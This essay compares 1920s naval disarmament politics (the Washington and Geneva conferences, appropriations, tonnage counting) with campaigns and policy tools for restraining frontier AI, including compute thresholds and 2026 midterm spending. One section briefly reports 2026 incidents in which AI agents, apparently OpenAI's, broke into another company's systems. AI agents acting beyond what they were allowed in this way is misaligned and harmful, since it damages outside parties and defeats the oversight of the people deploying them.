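Harding also widened Borah's proposal, which had named two foreign governments and one subject. His formal invitation, in *White House Press Release Announcing Invitations to Attend the Washington Conference*, added France and Italy, along with Pacific and Far Eastern questions. Tarbell thought the conference had to settle those quarrels, but Borah thought they would get in the way. In a September 1921 article that Teaching American History reproduces, he argued that governments would never disarm if they waited to settle everything else first.

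The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* concludes that Congress forced Harding to act. Much of the evidence supports this. Harding had called for "a big navy and a big merchant marine" in December, his allies had blocked Borah for months, and he stopped resisting only after the Senate had voted unanimously. But the June substitute suggests that he already meant to hold a conference and objected mainly to Congress telling him when and how. Borah probably did more to hasten the conference and make it hard for Harding to drop than to give him the idea.

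### The money Congress never refused

In 1921, Congress passed a naval act that requested a conference and paid for another year's work on the fleet. Congress did not stop any ships that year, but its power over money mattered because everyone had to guess what it would do in the following years.

Harding was one of those guessing. Lodge dined with him before the conference and found that he felt very strongly about finishing the six battlecruisers. But Harding also saw that he had to make an offer that would satisfy the country. Lodge expected Britain and Japan to refuse and take the blame. A month before the conference, Harding told a friendly journalist that if the other powers would not agree, the United States would race them. To do that, he needed Congress to keep paying. On this account, Harding had a reason to propose giving up ships he wanted, because Congress would be more willing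 to pay if foreigners had first turned down a serious offer.

Hughes made a similar calculation about naval bases. The Japanese navy wanted a battle fleet at least 70 per cent as strong as the American one, but American planners would allow only 60 per cent. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister, accepted the lower figure in return for limits on fortifying bases in the western Pacific. Hughes could agree to those limits because, as The National Interest explains, he believed Congress would never pay for major bases on Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime.

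A legislature can also use its control of money to build more. After the Geneva naval conference failed in 1927, the administration of President Calvin Coolidge asked Congress for 71 new ships. Churches and peace societies protested in great numbers, and in 1928 the House passed a much smaller bill, for 15 cruisers and an aircraft carrier. This was a real success for the campaigners, but supporters of the navy wanted the remaining cruisers quickly. Time magazine reported that the Senate passed the $274 million bill 68 to 12, with a requirement to begin all the ships within three years. Congress set that deadline over the objections of Coolidge, who thought it would be expensive and look warlike.

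### How heavily the fleets weighed on the taxpayer

Campaigners could stop ships by blocking appropriations, and people who wanted lower taxes had a reason to help them. Borah appealed to that interest in his September article. In a passage that said little about the horrors of war, he told businessmen that a real recovery required lower taxes, which required lower spending, which in turn required savage cuts to armaments.

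The burden was heaviest in Japan. The navy's budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending, according to The National Interest. The economy shrank by more than 8 per cent that year. Katō had championed the building programme, but he admitted that national wealth had not grown to match it and that he was at his wit's end. After the conference, Takahashi Korekiyo, the finance minister who had become prime minister, told parliament that Japan could now cut military spending and have a little left over.

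The American and British shares were much smaller. The federal government spent about $3.3 billion in the year that the 1921 naval act covered. The House's figure of $396 million would have been 12 per cent of that, and the Senate's, nearly $500 million, about 15 per cent. The navy can only have been the largest single expenditure in the American budget, as Fanning calls it, if one leaves out interest on the national debt, which cost nearly $1 billion a year. The British navy cost roughly £80 million in 1921–22, about 8 per cent of government spending of a little over £1 billion.

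American campaigners often used a far more dramatic figure, that over 90 per cent of federal spending in 1920 went on past and future wars. It came from Edward Rosa, a physicist at the government's Bureau of Standards who had taken up the study of public finance. He calculated 92.8 per cent, using appropriations for the year rather than money spent. About 68 points of that were for obligations from earlier wars, such as interest on war debt and soldiers' pensions, and the other 25 were for the army and navy. The figure is a fair measure of the cost of war in general, but a much weaker guide to the cost of battleships. If Congress had scrapped the entire fleet and dismissed every soldier, it would still have had to pay over two-thirds of what it appropriated that year. The year was also unusual because the government was still settling the bills of the First World War.

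The British figure of 8 per cent was enough to worry the government because the economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921 and the conservative press wanted spending cut. Lord Northcliffe and his brother Lord Rothermere, who owned several of the most widely read newspapers, had usually supported the navy. Now Northcliffe wanted the money for research into cancer and other diseases, and Rothermere attacked "the folly of the big battleship". Although the prime minister, David Lloyd George, was deeply attached to British supremacy at sea, he offered Rothermere the post of First Lord of the Admiralty, the civilian head of the navy. Rothermere declined, and Lloyd George gave the job to Lord Lee with orders to cut naval spending whatever the admirals said.

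In May 1921 Joseph Kenworthy, a member of parliament, asked Lloyd George to stop spending on new warships until the result of the US Senate's vote was known. Lloyd George replied that Britain had not yet received an invitation (Hansard 1921). A British government could stop that spending without new powers over anyone, because it alone funded the navy and could order fewer ships.

### Private money and private property

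Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 per cent in a year, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Much of this is for the data centres and chips that train and run AI models, but it also covers ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses. The $396 million naval bill of 1921 would be about $7 billion in today's money, so the four companies planned to spend roughly a hundred times as much. Their total is about a tenth of annual federal spending, close to the navy's share of the budget in 1921.

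None of the AI spending needs an appropriation, so a senator who dislikes it has no annual bill to hold up. The companies pay out of their profits and borrowing, and specialised AI companies raise money from investors, as Anthropic did with its $81 billion share offering. Customers and shareholders could withhold their money, but most of them spend or invest it because they want the product or the return. The protester outside Anthropic who asked colleagues not to buy its shares was attempting a private version of Brooks's amendment, but other buyers took the place of those who declined.

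Private funding also removes the argument that restraint saves taxpayers money. When Hughes gave up fifteen unfinished ships, American taxpayers lost what they had already spent but saved the cost of finishing and running them. A pause in AI would save taxpayers almost nothing and would probably cost them something, because governments tax the companies' profits and many people's pensions include the companies' shares. Businessmen were natural allies for Borah because their taxes helped pay for the fleet. Many businesses today supply AI companies with chips, buildings, electricity or finance, and would lose income during a pause.

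Ownership affects how easily a government can carry out an agreement. In 1922 each government could carry out its side of the treaty by giving orders to its own navy. A government that wanted a company to delete a model or leave a data centre empty would need legal authority over somebody else's property. In the United States the company could sue, and might argue that the government had taken its property and owed it compensation. Courts allow a good deal of safety regulation without compensation, so such a suit would not necessarily prevent a halt, but lawyers could use it to cause delay, a recourse that admirals in 1922 did not have.

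### What governments can still use

Governments have several other ways to influence a private developer. Many different people control these powers, and what happens if those people do nothing varies from one power to another.

| Means | Who holds it | What it can do | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress and the president; state legislatures | Forbid training or release, or attach conditions | Development continues |
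| Licensing | A federal agency, which Congress would first have to create | Refuse permission for a model | Development stops, once the law is in force |
| Liability | Courts, mostly under state law | Make developers pay for harm | Development continues |
| Procurement | The president, federal departments and state governments | Refuse to buy, or buy only on conditions | Development continues |
| Chip controls | The US Commerce Department; other governments in the supply chain | Keep advanced chips from foreign buyers | Existing controls stay in force |
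| Planning permission | Cities and counties | Refuse a site for a data centre | The company cannot build where it needs permission |
| Power permits and connections | State regulators, utilities and grid operators | Refuse or delay electricity, or charge more for it | The data centre waits |

Legislation is the most powerful of these and the hardest to get. Borah and King could hold up the naval bill because their opponents needed it to pass. Two senators who held up a bill to regulate AI today would help the developers, who could keep building in the meantime. Ending debate on a Senate bill normally takes 60 of 100 votes, so a minority can block a pause that most voters support. Legislators passed some AI laws in 2026, but none requires developers to get permission before training a model.

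A licensing law would come closest to putting AI campaigners in the position naval campaigners held in 1921. Under the halt in the Sanders–Casar bill, for example, delay would hurt the companies, which would have to win officials' approval. Campaigners would still have to win one very difficult vote, but after that they would be defending an existing rule. Appropriations gave the naval campaigners this advantage from the start.

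Liability and procurement can work without a new statute, but they act indirectly. Courts usually step in only after someone has been harmed, so a lawsuit would be no remedy for a disaster that killed everyone. The prospect of large damages might still make companies and their insurers more careful. A president can also refuse to buy from a developer or require safety tests as a condition of a contract. However, the government is only one of many customers for an AI model, whereas it was the sole customer for an American battleship.

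Chip controls look more promising, because very few companies can make the most advanced chips. So far the American government has mainly used the controls to keep those chips from China and other foreign buyers. This slows a rival but leaves American companies free to buy as many chips as they can afford. Using the controls to limit domestic developers would need a different policy and probably a new law.

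### Data centres bring some of the public's power back

Planning and power differ from most of the other means because a company needs approval before it can build. A county board can stop a data centre by refusing to rezone a field, much as Congress could have stopped a cruiser. The people affected also live nearby and can fill the meeting room.

The public also bears some of the cost of privately funded AI. When a utility builds new lines and power stations for data centres, it may spread part of the expense across every household's bill. By 2025 more than thirty states were also waiving sales tax on data-centre equipment. These waivers are in effect grants, and legislatures can end them. Residents can therefore object as Borah's businessmen did, by asking why they should pay, without needing an opinion about superintelligence.

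This helps to explain why data centres mattered to over half of voters in the November 2026 exit poll, even though AI itself ranked so low among their concerns. Voters seem to react more strongly to a building on the edge of town than to an AI model. But few of these voters are trying to restrain AI, and environmental damage is a more common reason for opposing data centres than distrust of the industry.

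Local opponents have stopped some data center projects. By March 2025, Data Center Watch, a research group that follows these disputes, had counted $64 billion of American projects blocked or delayed after local opposition. About $18 billion of that was blocked, and the $46 billion that was delayed may still go ahead. Opposition has grown since then. Some places have gone further and adopted moratoria, which are temporary bans on new applications. St Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents fought a large project there.

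The effect of a refusal depends on what the developer does next. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a proposed data centre, which would have given the site city water. The developer then proposed a cooling system that needed much less water and pursued the project on the same land, outside the city limits. The water savings were valuable to residents of a desert, but the refusal did not reduce the amount of computing the developer hoped to install.

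In other cases the developer can try to build elsewhere. After a pause in one state, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, other states or countries may still want the investment. Companies can also split a model's training between several sites, so no single site is indispensable. By contrast, a legislature that refused to fund a battleship in 1921 did not have to worry that the navy would have it built elsewhere.

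A stronger argument that local opposition restrains AI depends on scarcity. Electricity and grid connections are already hard to get. If enough places refuse at once, the remaining sites become more expensive and slower to develop, and companies end up with less computing power than they planned. Delay alone has some value to campaigners who want time for safety research. Local opposition could become a real limit if it spread to most of the states with spare power, or if state regulators began to refuse connections as a matter of policy.

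Even then, the companies would choose what to give up. Data centres run models for customers as well as training new ones, so a company short of capacity could raise its prices or limit its free service to keep its largest training run going. In 1921 Hughes could name the ships he wanted scrapped. A county board can decide how a piece of land is used, but it has no obvious authority over which model a company trains elsewhere.

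So far, opposition to data centres probably moves and delays more building than it prevents, and it restrains frontier AI only slightly. It could matter more as bargaining power. State legislators could offer to keep tax exemptions only for companies that accept outside safety tests, which would link the residents' grievance to the AI campaign's mildest demand. Many residents would be dissatisfied, since they would still get the data centre.

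## What the public can see and count: battleships and AI models

Residents who oppose a data centre can see what they are opposing, and they will know if the company builds it anyway. People who want a pause on training frontier models have neither advantage. Public campaigns, like treaty inspections, need something people can see and count. People have to be able to picture what they want limited and state their demand in a sentence. Later they have to be able to tell whether a government or company kept its promise, because otherwise it faces no consequences for breaking it.

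Battleships met these conditions well. AI models have more in common with the smaller warships that navies turned to after 1922, which did not meet them.

### Ships with names and weights

A battleship took years to build, in a shipyard where many people knew what they were building. The plan printed in Harding and Hughes named all 50 capital ships that the three largest navies could keep, from the *Maryland* to the *Kongo*. A reader could compare that list with the fleets without knowing about gunnery. The plan also required each government to tell the others which ship it was replacing, when it started and finished the new one, how much the new one weighed, and when it scrapped the old one. Governments could largely trust these reports because a 35,000-ton hull is very hard to hide.

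Tonnage was a fair measure of a battleship. Fanning explains that the delegates chose it because it was the simplest one available and because a ship's guns, armour, speed and age were usually related to its weight. Hughes could therefore express the whole bargain as a single ratio, 5:5:3. He proposed the same ratio for smaller ships, with 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers for the United States, the same for Britain, and 270,000 for Japan. Journalists could explain the ratio in one line and then use it to report the bargaining. When Japan held out for a larger share, or for the *Mutsu*, readers could follow the dispute because it concerned a percentage or a named ship.

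Even Admiral David Beatty, the professional head of the British navy and an opponent of disarmament, thought this had worked. In 1927 he advised his government not to reveal its proposals before the next conference, recalling that Hughes's surprise had "caught the imagination of the world" and made it difficult for any power to resist. Beatty was arguing about tactics and may have exaggerated, but he had no obvious reason to flatter the public.

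People could also see, without an expert's help, that some of the promises were being kept. In November 1924 the American navy took the unfinished battleship *Washington* out to sea and sank it with gunfire.

Counting capital ships could still mislead the public, because the treaty allowed the powers to turn some condemned hulls into aircraft carriers. Fanning calls the ten-year building holiday a sham for this reason. Hughes's list of Japanese ships to scrap included the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Newspapers could correctly cross both off the list of capital ships, but Japan completed them as carriers, and their aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941.

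### The move to cruisers

The treaty had capped the size and guns of each cruiser but not the number. Cruisers were lighter and more thinly armoured than battleships, and they scouted for the battle fleet, guarded convoys and hunted enemy merchant ships. They had normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, but navies now treated the treaty's limit of 10,000 as a target and built up to it. Fanning reports that Japan began four such cruisers in 1923. The British naval staff recommended 17 that year, and the General Board, a panel of senior American officers, asked for 16. The treaty was not the only cause, because American officers had wanted cruisers of that size even before the Washington conference.

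Weight was a much poorer guide to the strength of a cruiser. Designers could use 10,000 tons for guns, armour, speed or fuel, but they did not have enough for all four. The choice of gun was also hard. A 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds, so sailors could load it by hand and fire quickly. An 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and needed machinery, but it did more damage and was slightly more accurate beyond 8,000 yards. The General Board studied the question and chose the 8-inch gun, and Fanning suspects it did so because the gun was larger.

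The United States had few bases in the Pacific, so it wanted big cruisers that could carry fuel for long voyages. Britain wanted many small ones to patrol its trade routes. It also had several dozen merchant ships that could mount 6-inch guns in wartime. These ships would be more useful if enemy cruisers had no larger guns.

### Guns and tons at Geneva

The United States, Britain and Japan met at Geneva on 20 June 1927 to negotiate limits on cruisers. The Americans proposed a ceiling on each navy's total cruiser tonnage and wanted to choose their own ships within it. The British proposed to apply the 5:5:3 ratio only to heavy cruisers, which had 8-inch guns. Once the powers had agreed on how many to allow, later cruisers would have 6-inch guns and weigh no more than 7,500 tons, with no ceiling on the total. Britain said it needed 70 cruisers, 15 heavy and 55 light.

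These positions were hard to reconcile because the Americans were counting tons and the British were counting ships. The Americans eventually offered a maximum of 400,000 tons. Seventy cruisers within that limit would have averaged about 5,700 tons each, well below even the British figure for a light cruiser. The Americans thought Britain was demanding an enormous fleet, while the British thought the Americans wanted large ships for prestige.

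Lord Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at the Battle of Jutland, explained the figure of 70 cruisers to the conference. A fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's 15 capital ships required 25. That left 45 to protect trade. Twelve of those would be refuelling or under repair at any time, and the other 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. Fanning thinks this exact-sounding calculation showed only that 70 cruisers, or any other number, would be too few.

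The tonnage figures were no easier to follow, because the delegates kept changing what they counted.

| Date in 1927 | Proposal | Ships included | Tons for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June | American | Cruisers | 250,000 to 300,000 |
| Late June | British | Cruisers | 607,950 |
| 5 July | American | Cruisers | 400,000 at most |
| 8 July | Japanese | Cruisers and destroyers | 450,000 |
| 17 July | British and Japanese | All surface warships below capital ships | 500,000 |

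*Compiled from Fanning's account of the conference.*

The Japanese proposal of 8 July would have left Britain only about 228,000 tons for cruisers if it built the 221,600 tons of destroyers it wanted. A newspaper reader could still easily have thought the proposal more generous than the American one of 5 July.

Even the word "parity" became unclear. The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told the American ambassador that Britain wanted the "same parity for which you ask". On the same day he told Parliament that the Americans were entitled to whatever parity their needs required, and the British did not believe the Americans needed it. Both governments could therefore tell their voters that they accepted equality while disagreeing about what it meant.

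Politicians also struggled with the details. The American secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, wrote to President Coolidge that he did not understand all the technicalities and had to accept the navy's opinion. William Shearer, whom American shipbuilders had secretly hired, gave journalists at Geneva tables of gun calibres, elevations and tonnages. Fanning doubts that Shearer changed the result, but few reporters could have checked his tables, and their readers could not have done so.

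The public also did not know about a possible compromise, so campaigners could hardly have demanded it. In *War at the Peace Table*, Lisio (2014) reports that Coolidge had confidentially offered to base an agreement on the fighting value of ships, which would have let Britain have more of the small cruisers it wanted. Beatty quietly rejected the offer. In Lisio's account, which draws on long technical reports in the Admiralty's files, Beatty was hiding weaknesses in Britain's cruisers and had misled his own Cabinet to bring about the conference. Fanning instead blames confusion in London and two heads of government who did not care enough to overrule their admirals.

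The conference broke up on 4 August without a treaty. The public could see that it had failed, and the humorist Will Rogers joked that after two more such conferences the ocean would not hold all the cruisers. But people had no simple way to decide whom to blame, or whether to ask for smaller guns or less tonnage.

In 1929 the Americans suggested a "yardstick", a formula that would convert ships of different weight, armament and perhaps speed into a common unit. President Herbert Hoover and his secretary of state soon backed away from it, partly because they feared it would draw public opinion into a constantly shifting technical argument. The London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers without the yardstick. Leaders who already wanted a treaty could still reach agreement, but the complexity had moved the argument into their private talks. Fanning adds that the London limits were harder to check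 than those on battleships, because they covered several categories of ship with different weights.

The same cruisers were easy to understand when Congress had to pay for them. In 1928 church members could object to 71 new ships without being able to explain the case for an 8-inch gun. It probably helped that they were asking one government for fewer ships and did not have to compare three navies.

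### Finding a unit for AI

AI has no obvious equivalent of the ton. A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, and one file looks much like another. Lamberth and Scharre point out in their 2023 analysis of military AI, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, that a weapon with advanced software may look the same as one without it. Even inspecting the software would give little assurance, because the owner could change it afterward.

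One answer is to limit something physical that usually accompanies what people fear. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile, whatever they carried, because inspectors could count missiles more easily than they could tell which ones had nuclear warheads. Tonnage was a similar substitute in 1922. Frontier AI has several possible substitutes, which differ in how well a layperson could understand them and how well an outsider could check them.

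| Unit | Can a layperson grasp it? | Can outsiders check it? | How could a developer get round it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, the computation used to build a model | Barely | Only with company records or monitoring of the hardware | Train more efficiently, or spend more on running the model |
| Data-centre power | Yes, as a building and its electricity supply | Partly, from permits, grid connections and satellite images | Give training a larger share of existing power |
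| Chips | Yes, as a number of objects | Partly, from sales and customs records | Buy better chips, or rent them abroad |
| Capability tests | Yes, if the question is simple | Only with access to the model | Train for the test, or improve the model after it |
| Incidents | Yes | Only if somebody detects and discloses them | Keep quiet |

Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, measured in operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also assess the model's risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A California law of 2025 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If one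 AI chip can do 400 trillion useful operations a second, ten thousand of them would reach the European threshold in about 29 days and the Californian one in about 290.

Neither law forbids a larger model, but a developer that crosses the threshold must complete paperwork and tests. Both thresholds apply to each model separately, as the Washington limit of 10,000 tons applied to each cruiser, so a company can train as many models as it can afford. Campaigners who want to cap AI development as a whole would need a limit on each developer's total computing, which neither law sets.

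Few people have a feel for the difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, although the second is ten times the first. This may not prevent public pressure for a limit, since most newspaper readers in 1921 had no firsthand sense of a battleship's weight either. They could, however, picture a ship and understand that a heavier one was usually more powerful. With AI, the relationship between compute and ability keeps changing. Lamberth and Scharre cite evidence that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance on a standard image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If language models improved at that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using only 10²⁵ about two and a half years later. The new model would have the same abilities but fall below the California threshold. Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up, but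 it would then cover more and more small developers, and the public would have to follow a changing limit.

Developers can also get better results from a model after training. In 2023 Lamberth and Scharre thought training was the best point to control compute, because running a finished model generally took much less. Since then developers have made models more capable by letting them work longer on each question. Developers can also run thousands of copies of one model together. A training threshold excludes all of that computation, so a company could stay below it and spend the money on running its models instead.

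Open weights cause a different problem, because anybody with suitable hardware can run and adapt a model once its developer has published the weights. Lamberth and Scharre note that open equivalents of two of OpenAI's early models, GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E, appeared 14 and 15 months after the originals. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's LLaMA did. Hughes's plan barred governments from passing warships to other navies, but a government that sold a ship would at least have had one fewer. Someone who shares weights still has them, and a promise to delete a published model would mean very little because others could keep their copies.

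Chips are easier to picture because they are physical objects. Lamberth and Scharre explain that a limit on chips can work even if a few boxes are smuggled, because a developer needs thousands of chips for one project. Counting chips has the same weakness as counting cruisers, since one new chip may do the work of several old ones. Restrictions also give foreign manufacturers a reason to develop equipment that the controlling government cannot block.

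A data centre comes closest to a battleship in size and cost, and people already campaign against individual ones. But what happens inside matters more than the building itself, and a hall of chips looks much the same from the road whether it is training a new model or answering customers' questions. When OpenAI paused training on its most capable model in the summer of 2026, the public learned of it from OpenAI, since the pause left no visible sign comparable to an empty slipway.

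Capability tests measure what people are worried about. Anyone can understand the question of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, but the answer depends on which tools the tester gives the model, how long it works and how hard the tester tries. A developer can also declare a model safe and then make it more capable the following month. The Sanders–Casar ban would depend on a similar judgement, because it covers systems that match people across a broad range of tasks. Nobody in 1922 could seriously dispute that the battleship *Mutsu* existed, but two honest experts could disagree about whether a particular model had crossed the ban's threshold.

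Governments might still be able to enforce a limit. Lamberth and Scharre find that simple bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules with exceptions, but the United States and the Soviet Union still made several agreements with complicated counting rules. It helped that only two countries had to agree and that the rules applied to peacetime production. Trusted inspectors could help make complicated limits workable for AI by reading company records that the public never sees and announcing whether each company had complied. The public would again have a simple answer, although, unlike the sinking of the *Washington*, that answer would depend on the inspectors' independence.

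### Incidents without an object

Public pressure for AI restraint may not need an object as easy to see and count as a battleship. The break-ins of 2026 had dates, victims and culprits, and people could understand that an AI company's agents had attacked another company without knowing how the agents were trained. The naval campaign also depended on the memory of the war, which made people care about the ships.

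An incident gives people a reason to demand action, but they may disagree about which action. After a break-in, one person may want stronger barriers around test systems and another may want a halt to training. A company can strengthen the barriers, truthfully say it has responded, and go on to train a larger model. Hughes described the danger and the remedy in the same speech, and listed the ships to scrap.

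Incidents are also a poor way to judge whether a promise was kept. A quiet year might mean that models have become safer, companies ran fewer risky tests, or nobody noticed or reported what happened. It took OpenAI about a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and outsiders would usually know less. So far there is only weak evidence that incidents can substitute for a visible object such as a battleship, because they alarmed activists and politicians but barely moved Gallup's measure of what worries the country.

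Compulsory reporting would help. The California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and the office is due to publish a yearly summary from 2027. But the summary will be anonymous, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies were responsible.

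## Fear of a rival: opponents at home and public opinion abroad

Even a limit that everybody could check at home would not satisfy people who expect a foreign competitor to ignore it. They make the rival argument, which is that restraint at home hands the advantage to a competitor abroad. Someone can accept everything campaigners say about the dangers of a race and still think that losing it would be worse. The argument also suits people who earn money from building, or who would want a bigger fleet or a stronger model anyway. This section therefore looks at who made the argument in each period before asking whether the rival would really have refused to stop.

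### Navy leagues, patriots and a paid lobbyist

In 1909 public pressure led Britain to build more battleships. The Admiralty feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its shipbuilding, and asked for six new dreadnoughts, the big-gun battleships that had made older ones obsolete. Ministers who wanted to save money, among them David Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, offered four. Conservative politicians and newspapers took up the slogan "We want eight, and we won't wait", and within months the government had ordered all eight. Germany turned out to have built fewer ships than the alarmists had predicted. Battleships were easy for the public to picture and count, which suited a campaign for building more of them as well as it suited one for limiting them.

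The Navy League, a British society founded in the 1890s to press for a strong fleet, nevertheless praised the Washington treaty. According to *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain*, the league argued that only an international agreement could replace competitive shipbuilding, and that no naval power then threatened civilisation. Its chairman and general secretary had brought about this change in policy. Five senior members resigned from the executive committee, many branches rebelled, and the split nearly destroyed the league. Patrick Hannon, a Conservative member of parliament who left in late 1921, called the league a "bedraggled and demoralised kitchen-maid" of the League of Nations Union.

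The Navy League soon changed back. In 1924 Ramsay MacDonald's first Labour government suspended work on a naval base at Singapore, and the league warned that a disarmed empire would tempt foreign rivals. It backed the British refusal to compromise on cruisers at Geneva in 1927. By the London conference of 1930 it was sending leaflets to members of parliament and holding meetings around the country. In February, the month MacDonald received the women's deputation, one of these meetings unanimously called for no further reduction in the fleet.

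Churchill was the main speaker at that meeting. He told the former prime minister Arthur Balfour privately that the Foreign Office had informally let him know beforehand that a speech threatening the government if it gave way any more would be "extremely welcome". The government's own diplomats had invited some of the pressure on it, presumably to show the other delegations that Britain could concede nothing further. Later that year the Admiralty treated the new treaty's tonnage limit as a target and asked the league to campaign for Britain to build the full amount allowed.

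This activity did not prevent the London treaty, and *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* concludes that the league could not claim to have directly influenced any particular decision on disarmament. Gilbert Murray, who chaired the League of Nations Union, said that the treaty's opponents fought and spoke like a minority. But they had more access to powerful people than most minorities do. A future prime minister appeared on their platform, and the Admiralty privately encouraged them.

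In the United States, the Daughters of the American Revolution also began by helping. This patriotic society for women descended from supporters of American independence lent its Washington hall for the 1921 conference. Its president, Anne Rogers Minor (1921), told members in *A Message From the President General* that another war would probably wipe out civilisation and might mean "the extinction of the race". She still distrusted people who raised a "hue and cry" for disarmament. She argued that no nation would give up its weapons while a neighbour was teaching its children to hate and planning a war of revenge. She declined to name the neighbour, but probably meant Germany.

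Her version of the rival argument was serious because she also explained what would make restraint safe. She wanted the United States to join an association of nations and announce that it would oppose any aggressor, so that other countries could reduce their forces to a minimum. A supporter of the League of Nations could have agreed with nearly all of this.

The society's later attacks were cruder. LoCasto and Sklar trace them to the Red Scare of 1919–20, when American politicians and newspapers hunted for revolutionaries. A report by New York's legislature alleged that socialists were using the pacifist movement to reach the educated classes. Critics soon discredited the report, but patriotic societies kept using it as a handbook for identifying subversives. The Daughters' magazine at first denounced pacifism in general terms, but by the mid-1920s the society was attacking the leaders of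 peace organisations by name and accusing them of un-American activities.

Minor had said that a foreign government might break its word, and campaigners could answer that by proposing inspections or a guarantee. No treaty clause could answer the later accusation that they were working for the enemy. Campaigners faced this accusation in Britain as well as in the United States. At a Navy League meeting in 1927, Lord Linlithgow said that people who asked Britain to disarm in an armed world were either imbeciles or in the pay of its enemies.

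Three American shipbuilding companies paid William Shearer, a lobbyist for a larger navy, to go to Geneva that year. The public found out only because he sued the companies in 1929 for more than $250,000 in fees, on top of the roughly $50,000 they had already paid him. President Hoover condemned the arrangement and the Senate investigated. The companies maintained that they had hired him only as an observer.

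Fanning's doubt that Shearer changed the result seems right, since the British and American admirals disagreed independently of him. The scandal may have mattered more than his work at Geneva. It broke a few months before the London conference, and supporters of a treaty could easily answer critics by pointing out that some of the alarm about British cruisers had come from a man whose employers hoped to build American cruisers. This was unfair to the officers who sincerely wanted more ships, but it probably weakened their case.

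### Both sides' money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and investors have spent far more than the shipbuilders did, and much more openly. They have mainly used super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* describes two super PAC networks on opposite sides of regulation, and *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes what each wanted.

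| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Backers include | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress supported | 48 | 17 |
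| Elected | 41, with two races not yet called | 10 |

*Spending and results from NDTV Profit, where Public First's spending is its own figure; aims from Stan.*

Many of the candidates behind Leading the Future's apparent win had safe seats and would have won anyway, and some had hardly any record on AI. The spending figures are also uncertain. Stan cites an independent tracker that counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, well below the networks' combined total in the table. The tracker left out races for state office, such as the Florida governorship, on which Leading the Future spent over $2 million, but that explains only a little of the gap.

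The competitive races went worse for the industry. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI committees had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve such races called by the next morning, and had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. However, The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the crypto industry alone spent $64 million trying to defeat Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, so most of White's total seems to have little to do with AI.

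In June, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. Stan notes that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's money may therefore have removed one supporter of regulation without putting an opponent in his place. OpenAI employees also objected so strongly to the spending that Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million.

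The other was the Senate race in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, by Stan's count, while NDTV Profit puts the figure at over $4.1 million. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. The nickname suggests that the industry's support had become something opponents could use against a candidate, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also concludes that anger over data centres helped Democrats. Still, Graham could have lost without the nickname, because voters were unhappy about the cost of living and the war in Iran, and a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections.

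Advocates of safeguards also had failures. Seven of Public First's 17 candidates lost. A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, did better with a narrower method. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that the group spent more than $1 million against two candidates, Jimmy Gomez in California and Aaron Flint in Montana, and both lost. Leading the Future had spent over half a million dollars supporting Flint.

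Winning candidates also do not always follow their backers' wishes. Leading the Future helped Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, win his race, but he supported state AI regulations that its donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. Jimmy Panetta of California was closer to the network's position and stressed "American innovation and competitiveness". Politicians usually state the rival argument in mild terms like these.

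Leading the Future can lose elections and still prevent new federal rules, because regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, as its spokesman Jesse Hunt pointed out. But the network also wants Congress to override state laws, which normally takes 60 votes too. If Congress does nothing, laws like the one Bores helped to write remain in force. This gives supporters of safety rules leverage and the industry a reason to bargain.

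Companies that build AI paid for much of both campaigns. The nearest naval parallel is Andrew Carnegie, whose steel company sold armour plate to the American navy before he endowed a foundation for international peace. Shearer's $50,000 would be worth a little under $1 million today, less than a fiftieth of what either AI network spent. NDTV Profit observes that both networks are enthusiastic about AI and disagree mainly about its rules. Neither spent its money seeking a pause or a treaty, so a voter who followed only their advertisements would have heard an argument about safeguards but nothing about those stronger demands.

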